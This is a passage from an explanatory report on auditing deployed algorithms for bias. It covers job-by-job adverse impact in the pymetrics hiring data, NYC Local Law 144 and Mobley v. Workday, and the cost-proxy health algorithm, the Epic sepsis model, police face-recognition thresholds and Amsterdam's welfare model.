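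Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the selection rates of the most-selected group and the group of interest, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. Suppose a tool selects 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. The position counts if there are 300 white and 100 Black applicants, since $z$ is 2.6, but not if there are 120 and 40, since $z$ falls to 1.7 even though the ratio is the same.

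The researchers tested hundreds of positions, so they then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which held the false discovery rate at 5%. They also report the uncorrected counts, because a regulator investigating one employer might reasonably look only at that employer's result.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions (corrected) |
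|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 82 positions are 10.62% of the positions tested for Black applicants, a subset of all 1,746. These 82 were large, so they received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one. The 47 positions received 14.74% of Asian applicants' applications, and 18.53% of Asian applicants applied to at least one.

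Chance is unlikely to explain the results for Black applicants. The test makes false alarms somewhat more likely, because it picks the comparison group after seeing which one did best. But the results for Hispanic applicants should be about as noisy, since they sent in slightly fewer applications than Black applicants, and only 6 positions showed adverse impact against them.

The gaps in the affected positions were also large. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants to those positions would have gone forward if the tool had recommended them at the same rate as the most-selected group. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points, while the pooled gap between Black and white applicants was less than 6. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or 25 points.

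Grouping positions by occupation hid most of this adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with a ratio below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures are based on 8 and 10 positions, respectively. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, even though a sixth of the positions showed adverse impact after correction.

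Only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women, and only one showed it against men. Yet 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, a higher share than the equivalent figure for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because splitting four groups into eight makes it more likely that the most-selected group has an unusually high selection rate.

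### Two different pooled ratios

The paper's tables list an "aggregate impact ratio" of 0.839 for Black applicants, but its stated selection rates give 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90. According to a table note, the figures use a "microaverage across positions". The most likely explanation is that 0.839 is an average of the ratios from separate positions, each measured against the group with the highest selection rate for that position.

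The ratio for white applicants supports this. They had the highest pooled rate, so a ratio of pooled rates would be exactly 1, but the tables give 0.962. In addition, averaging the ratios for each occupational group, weighted by the number of positions, gives 0.843 for Black applicants, close to the published figure.

In the two-job example, group B has a ratio of 0.67 in job 1 and 1.00 in job 2, where it is the most-selected group. Both groups average 0.83, while the pooled ratio is 1.00, so both calculations pass the four-fifths rule. Averaging the job ratios keeps opposite gaps from canceling, but every group's average falls below 1 when results vary between jobs, even by chance. A report that gives an "aggregate" ratio needs to state which calculation it used.

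In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, compares the result to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The tables support this only in part, because only four positions show adverse impact against white applicants. More would show it if the tool had strongly favoured Black over white applicants in many positions. Dilution probably matters more, since about three quarters of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the test found no adverse impact, and these outweighed the rest in the total.

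### Rejected everywhere

The same records track applicants across employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If each application had been rejected independently at the average rate in the data, 41.8%, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%.

Bommasani and colleagues use a more careful baseline, calculated from each position's own rejection rate. For three applications, the baseline is how often three different people, each applying to a different firm, would all be rejected. They compare this with how often one person who applies to all three firms is rejected by all of them. The observed rate was higher than the baseline for every number of applications.

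The system's design could produce repeated rejections in two ways. The company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application in that period. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, so someone who applied to two positions with the same model was in effect assessed once. Few applicants did that, so most of the repeated rejections came from different models that gave the same result.

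The paper treats the pattern as a possible sign of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers rely on one vendor. It compares the pattern with results from an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. Rejections in that experiment closely matched the independence baseline.

This comparison is weak because Kline and colleagues designed their CVs to be equally appealing apart from the traits under study, which removed the differences in ability that would make several employers reject the same person. Real applicants do differ, and some would be rejected repeatedly even if every firm used its own recruiters. The pymetrics records contain no separate measure of ability, as the researchers acknowledge, so the excess could come from the shared vendor, real differences between applicants, or both. The 4% figure also describes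 only about 20 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions.

A simulation estimated how many applications people would need to avoid being rejected everywhere. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 people with 495 models, and every person was recommended by at least 52 of them. But when the simulated applicants chose at random among models related to the ones they had really faced, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

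### What the records leave out

Race is missing for about 60% of applicants, so Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to be underestimates. This is right for the number of people affected, since applicants whose race is unknown can't be counted. It is less clear for percentages, because employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data, and those that allowed it may have had better or worse models than the others.

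Passing the test also means little for positions with few Black applicants. The paper required at least 30 applicants per position who had stated their race, apparently of any race, so some of the 772 positions may have had only a handful of Black applicants.

The study's outcome is whether the tool recommended an applicant, not whether the applicant was hired. Some clients sorted applicants into three or five tiers instead of two, and an employer that interviewed only the top tier could have had a lower impact ratio than the one in the study. People may also have overruled the tool. The records don't show who would have done the work well, so nobody can tell whether a position's gap reflects a real requirement of the job or a game unrelated to the work.

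Adverse impact therefore warrants investigation but does not prove illegal discrimination. An employer can defend a practice by showing that the job requires it, and the challenger can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would work as well. Many of the positions may not fall under US law. Among applicants who gave a country, only about a third lived in the United States, and the most common city was London.

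Even with these limits, this is much stronger evidence about hiring tools than an audit with invented CVs. The 10.62% shouldn't be applied to other products, because it comes from one vendor, whose games may behave quite differently from a program that reads CVs. The lesson about pooling doesn't depend on that number and holds for any vendor that serves many jobs.

### What New York City requires

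New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an automated tool to screen people for a job in the city. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates at least 10 business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). The city has enforced the law since July 5, 2023.

The city's rules require the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each group by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor bases the ratio on the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rules set no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

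The median can be a poor approximation of the cutoff an employer uses. In the earlier example of a name that raised applicants' scores, the impact ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.70 as the share accepted fell from half to a tenth. An audit that used the median as the cutoff would report 0.85 even if the employer interviewed only the top tenth.

The rules also let a vendor give the auditor past data from several employers. An employer can rely on the resulting audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling the data makes sense for a new customer with no records, and it produces larger samples. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example seems to merge data across jobs and even employers. Such an audit would give the two-job tool a ratio of 1.0, and would have put every racial group at pymetrics above 0.8.

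They recommend that auditors measure each position separately. Alongside the pooled ratio, a vendor could publish the number of positions tested, the number with an impact ratio below 0.8, and the share of applicants those positions cover. It would also need to list separately the positions with too few applicants to test, because otherwise a vendor with hundreds of them would appear to have excellent results.

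Few employers seem to publish bias audits or notices to applicants. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have concluded that the law didn't apply to them, so the published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

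Official enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's team found 17 instances of possible non-compliance at the same companies, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

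Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently, did little proactive checking and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes. Separately, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but they will miss the same thing unless the city also changes what auditors calculate.

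### Mobley v. Workday

The main US court case about hiring algorithms has not yet tested anyone's selection rates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at firms that used its products. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday is a vendor, so the court first had to decide whether Mobley could sue it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of its customers. The court reasoned that employers had plausibly handed Workday their usual task of rejecting and advancing candidates.

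In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. The group may include millions of people, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The approval was conditional, and the standard for it was low. Mobley had to allege a common policy (the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants) but did not have to prove that the system disadvantaged older people.

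Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, though their rulings don't bind the court in California. The judge declined to dismiss the claims. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, concludes that the widely discussed order of March 6 changed little. In June the judge also allowed some claims under California law to proceed (People of Color in Tech, *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed*, 2026). The case was still in discovery in April, when each side must hand over evidence, and no court has ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate.

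Pooling results across jobs could matter a great deal once the parties analyse the data. A collective action is strongest if one tool affected everyone in the group similarly. If the gaps are concentrated in a minority of jobs, as they were at pymetrics, job-by-job figures would strengthen the case of people who applied to those jobs, but Workday could also use them to argue that the applicants don't belong in a single group.

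### Federal policy on disparate impact

The pymetrics results matter legally because of disparate impact, the theory that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal, even without proof of intent, if it falls more heavily on one group. The records show no sign that pymetrics or its clients meant to exclude Black applicants, and the company tried to prevent it, so a law that covered only intentional discrimination would hardly apply to those 82 positions.

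The federal government is now withdrawing its support for this theory. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order directed the EEOC, the federal job-discrimination agency, to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, including by dropping lawsuits. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the relevant parts of Title VII are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. The Justice Department says the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their intent.

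That objection has some merit. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.7 might lower the cutoff for one race, which would be intentional discrimination. But it could also check whether the games predict job performance and drop those that don't. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the theory on this ground in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She says the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

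The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. Workers can still sue, and states and cities can enforce their own laws. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers, who might rely on it and then lose in court.

Before the December vote, the National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected that the EEOC's repeal of its selection guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, would take effect in January 2027. New York City's audits will still require impact ratios because the city's rules don't depend on the federal ones.

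A lack of records may be a bigger problem than the threshold. On the day of that vote, the EEOC also voted to end the annual reports in which large companies list their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that the data encouraged companies to favour some groups and that investigators can still subpoena what they need. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against ending the reports, said the change would make discrimination harder to prove.

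Those reports would not have revealed the pattern at pymetrics, because they count employees, not applicants. A job-by-job audit requires records of who applied for each position and whom the tool rejected. The 1978 guidelines also required employers to keep such records, but Seyfarth notes that the EEOC is seeking to repeal those duties through a separate rule, which was still a proposal in mid-2026. If employers stop collecting applicants' race, auditors will have to guess it from names and addresses, and some of those guesses will be wrong.

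## Health, face recognition and welfare systems after release

At pymetrics, job-by-job records showed gaps that a pooled ratio had hidden. Other systems in use have had different problems. A health algorithm predicted the wrong outcome, and a sepsis alarm worked much better in some hospitals than in others. A police face search system produced false matches at very unequal rates across groups at some settings. At a stricter setting, it produced no false matches but missed more of the people it should have found. In Amsterdam, a welfare model that looked fair in testing was unfair in a new direction when the city used it on live applications.

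### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to identify the patients at highest risk. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues audited one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review.

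The software used each patient's predicted health care costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients have less access to care, so US health systems spend less on them than on equally ill white patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

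Suppose that each chronic condition leads to $4,000 of treatment a year in group A but only $3,000 in group B, whose members find it harder to see a doctor. In each group, 100 patients have three conditions and 50 have four. A program that predicts costs perfectly gives them these scores:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Three conditions (100 patients) | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Four conditions (50 patients) | $16,000 | $12,000 |

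If there are 200 places for the costliest patients, 150 go to group A and 50 to group B. Ranking patients by their number of conditions would give each group 100 places. The scores are perfectly calibrated for cost, because everyone with a score of $12,000 costs $12,000. But at that score, patients in group A have three conditions and those in group B have four.

In the real data, removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from calculating who would have qualified, not from a trial.

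An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to selection rates would have wrongly concluded that the software put white patients at a disadvantage. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected for help, so they were roughly 1.5 times as likely as white patients to be selected. To find the real problem, an auditor also needs a measure closer to the programme's purpose, such as each patient's number of active chronic conditions.

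Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version of the algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026). They also cautioned that they had studied one algorithm at one medical centre. The 2025 study of racial biases presents a method for comparing possible target outcomes before building a model, but the method was tested on the records of only 1,024 patients.

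*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) argues that adding information to a model doesn't fix a wrong target and can make the selection of patients worse. For example, if people who live near a hospital use it more at the same level of illness, adding their distance from it improves predictions of cost but also moves them up the list, although they are no sicker.

### The Epic sepsis model in different hospitals

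Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it.

Andrew Wong and colleagues published a large outside test of the model in 2021, covering 38,455 hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the alert threshold they tested, the model found 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. About 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. At those rates, the model would flag 22 of them, miss 44, and raise false alarms for about 159 other patients. Doctors had used the model without noticing these error rates because they see alerts one patient at a time.

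Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and got 0.65. But the pooled figure is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital, because chance explained little of the variation between sites. Individual validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Epic's figures may have been accurate for its three sites, but other hospitals could not assume the same results.

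Epic objected to the 2021 study, saying the researchers had not tuned the model for the hospital, as customers are meant to do. Tuning can set a better threshold, but moving the threshold doesn't change the AUC. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which was a design problem because an order could raise the score when a doctor already suspected an infection.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For comparison, they set the threshold at each health system so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases.

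| Health system | Share of visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold needed | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version of Epic's model outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. This time Epic's own AUC range, 0.83 to 0.86, was close to the outside results. All four health systems had retrained the model first, so the study can't show how well it works without retraining.

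A hospital can't copy another's settings. If Michigan used MetroHealth's threshold of 35 instead of 14, it would find fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC and a third of Oregon's false positive rate, but its alerts had lower precision than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department, but at the other two sites most began later. The mix of patients at Emory and MetroHealth probably helps too, because half of the visits there lasted about five hours or less, and many of those patients may have been easy to recognise as low-risk.

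The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. The precision figures in the table count each visit once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model gave a usable warning in only about 42% of all cases there. Few tools could warn staff about a patient who arrives with sepsis, but the 60% figure could still lead a hospital to expect more warnings than it would get.

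An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major differences in performance beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. It compared AUCs, which don't show whether a shared threshold misses more cases in one group. The differences between hospitals were large enough that a buyer should look at them first.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

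### Face recognition and the choice of threshold

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft, one of the vendors, quickly improved its results for Black women by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026).

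Face recognition software identifies people, which is a different task from guessing their sex. It gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. For *FRTE Demographics*, NIST, the US standards agency, sets one threshold for each algorithm so that about 1 in 33,000 comparisons of different people produces a false match overall. It then calculates the false match rate for each group by comparing different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

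In the March 2025 results, the most accurate algorithm produced false matches 358 times as often for West African women over 65 (about 1 in 50) as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 (about 1 in 15,000). Even the men's rate is higher than the overall rate of 1 in 33,000, probably because the overall rate includes easy comparisons, such as an old man with a young woman.

For the ten most accurate algorithms, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. Missed matches, which depend heavily on photo quality, varied much less between groups. False matches also occur with perfect photos when an algorithm tends to give higher similarity scores to different people from the same group.

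The most extreme ratios are uncertain because they divide one small group's noisy rate by another's. Some false matches may come from photographs filed under the wrong name, an error that could be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the Federation of American Scientists that the company's racial differences in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5, though a vendor has an interest in reporting a low figure. The federation also compared successive products from the same companies. Some companies had reduced the ratios considerably within two or three years, while others had not, and a few ratios had grown.

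A tiny false match rate can become large when a program searches a whole database. If $N$ is the number of photographs in the database and FMR is the false match rate for one comparison, the chance that a search returns at least one wrong person is

$$1 - (1 - FMR)^N \approx N \times FMR$$

as long as the result is small. Grother (2026), a NIST researcher, gives an example in the slides for *Face Recognition*. A database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, with false match rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. If police search for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the database, the approximation gives about 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second. The first group gets 25 times as many false matches although it is only a quarter of the size. Some algorithms don't follow this formula, so testers have to measure them directly.

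### What the British police test found

The UK's Police National Database lets officers compare a suspect's photograph with custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the database's face-search software using photographs of 401 volunteers. Testers searched about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The volunteer's own photograph was in the database for some searches but not others.

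Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. A report could have stopped there and called the system 99.9% accurate for everyone. The differences appeared when the testers applied thresholds:

| Threshold | Right person found, Black | Right person found, white | False match, Black | False match, white | False match gap | False match ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
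| 0.90 | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 points | None |
| 0.85 | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.6 points | None |
| 0.80 | 99.2% | 98.7% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 5.5 points | About 140 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 21.3 points | 10 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 39.4 points | 4 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software makes no false matches in any group but finds the right person less often for Black people. At 0.80, that gap disappears, but false match rates differ greatly between groups. Lowering the threshold further makes the difference between those rates much larger in percentage points but their ratio much smaller. A vendor and a critic could both quote this table accurately and reach opposite conclusions.

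The ratio of 140 is uncertain because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, as it would if only one volunteer had been falsely matched. The difference between the rates is well established, because 5.5% is much too high to be due to chance.

Reporting error rates by race alone hides the large gap between Black women and Black men. At a match threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 4.0% for Asian people.

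A false match can make a suspect of someone in the database, so the National Physical Laboratory calculated whose photographs would wrongly come up first at a threshold of 0.70. Black women would make up 37% of the wrong top results if police searched equally for all six combinations of race and sex, and 9% if searches followed the pattern of arrests. The laboratory concludes that whom police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the totals, but Black women account for only about 1% of those arrests, so their 9% share is still far out of proportion.

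The test was easier than police work in some ways. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and the real database is about 100 times larger than the one tested. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the real database holds more than 19 million custody photographs. If the software follows Grother's formula, the same threshold would produce many more false matches in a database of that size.

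Wilding and Boffey also report that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Raising the threshold also produces fewer potential suspects, because it removes correct matches along with false ones. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

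*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, published by Biometric Update, reports that the software dated from 2020 and that its maker had updated it several times since. The Home Office says it has bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That claim is weaker than it sounds if the new algorithm was tested on about as many people as the old software, which was tested on 401 volunteers. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software had a false match rate of 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, and the laboratory considered even that difference too small to be significant with that number of volunteers.

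A similar dispute in the United States was about the confidence threshold for a match. The American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's software matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people, and that people of colour were over-represented among these false matches. Amazon replied that the group had used the default threshold of 80%, while its documentation recommended 99% for police work. Both points matter, because many users never change a default.

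Human review doesn't reliably catch face recognition errors. The software tends to fail on photographs that people also find difficult, and people are worse at recognising faces from races other than their own. As of March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States were linked to face recognition, mostly of Black people. In one case, police arrested Christopher Gatlin after a search with a grainy photograph of a partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail.

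### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair system for screening welfare applications. It spent hundreds of thousands of euros, consulted academics and asked welfare recipients for advice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The system, Smart Check, scored each application and sent those above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. None of its 15 inputs directly gave the applicant's sex or ethnic background.

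Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model with results that the city calculated on its own records. The original version gave these figures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

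The city chose to equalise the "false positive share" (second row) because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants on that measure, but it was unfair to Dutch applicants on the measure in the last row, because it was more often wrong when it flagged them.

The false positive share is a percentage of everyone in a group, including people whom the city was right to investigate. The table implies that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. An honest non-Dutch applicant would therefore still have been more likely to face an investigation than an honest Dutch one.

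To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose that 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the records warranted investigation. If the 40 each get a weight of 1.25 and the 60 each get 0.83, both groups count as 50. The other 60 Western applicants get a weight of 0.83 and the other 40 non-Western applicants get 1.25, so they also count as 50 each group. In the reweighted data, nationality no longer predicts who warrants investigation.

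This worked on the test data. The original model had wrongly flagged non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western ones, and the new one wrongly flagged the two groups at about the same rate. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

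Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed. The theorems rule out equality on all measures at once when base rates differ, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together.

From June to August 2023, the city piloted the model on all incoming applications. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. In late November, the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

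The extra investigations probably happened because the model's training data led it to overestimate the risk for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city could have raised the threshold to compensate.

The change in the direction of bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier data, or the reweighting may have corrected for a pattern that no longer existed. Chance may also explain some of the change, since the pilot lasted only three months and Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error for the gaps. The city also could not reproduce some of its earlier results exactly. The pilot is good evidence that equal results on old data don't guarantee equal results on new applications, but it doesn't show that reweighting causes the opposite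 bias.

### People who were never selected

Records from a working system usually give the outcome only for people the system selected. If a city investigates 200 of 1,000 applicants and finds a problem with 120, it knows that 60% of its flags were right. It doesn't know how many of the other 800 it should have investigated, so it can't calculate the true or false positive rate. Amsterdam's measure, the false positive share, has a practical advantage because it requires outcomes only for the people flagged.

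Checking a random sample of the others would help. If the city investigated 100 of the 800 and found a problem with 5, it could estimate that it had missed 40 people and that its true positive rate was 75%. With a sample that small, the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 90%. Comparing the rate between groups would take many more checks.

The missing outcomes affect training as well as testing. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, so the training data had no cases of people whom caseworkers had never investigated. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect some groups, the model could have learned to flag those groups too often.

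In the sepsis study, patients counted as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so those with untreated sepsis appear in the data as healthy, just as undertested patients do. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that define a case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

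A record of what a system did also doesn't show what people would have done without it. Amsterdam had this comparison before the pilot, when it found that caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men and non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones. During the pilot the model replaced the caseworkers completely, so nobody can tell whether they would have treated the same applicants better or worse, including the women the model wrongly flagged.

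The city could have kept the comparison by assigning a random half of the applications to caseworkers. Hospitals can do something similar by showing alerts to staff for some patients and not others. In a randomised trial published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues found that patients in an emergency department got antibiotics sooner when staff saw sepsis warnings. The 2026 study of Epic's second version had no such comparison group, so it can't show whether the model saves lives.

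Random investigations put people through a stressful process without any reason to suspect them. Before its pilot, Amsterdam had experts review flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants. Extending those reviews to a random sample of unflagged applications would have provided some of the missing outcomes without home visits.

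## What developers publish and what rules require

Few buyers can study a model's record after release, as researchers did with the sepsis alarm. Most depend on what the developer publishes, often in a model card. This is a short document that describes a model's intended use, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They mainly asked developers to report results separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, and to explain their choice of metrics and thresholds.

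"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the program labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

### What surveys of reporting find

Model cards are now common, but many omit the test results they were proposed to report. In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation blank. The site hosts many small projects, so the study provides little evidence about the largest companies.

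For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) collected 186 reports that developers of better-known models issued at release, and 248 later sources, mostly outside studies and leaderboards. They scored each on seven topics, including bias, unequal performance between groups, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to interpret the result.

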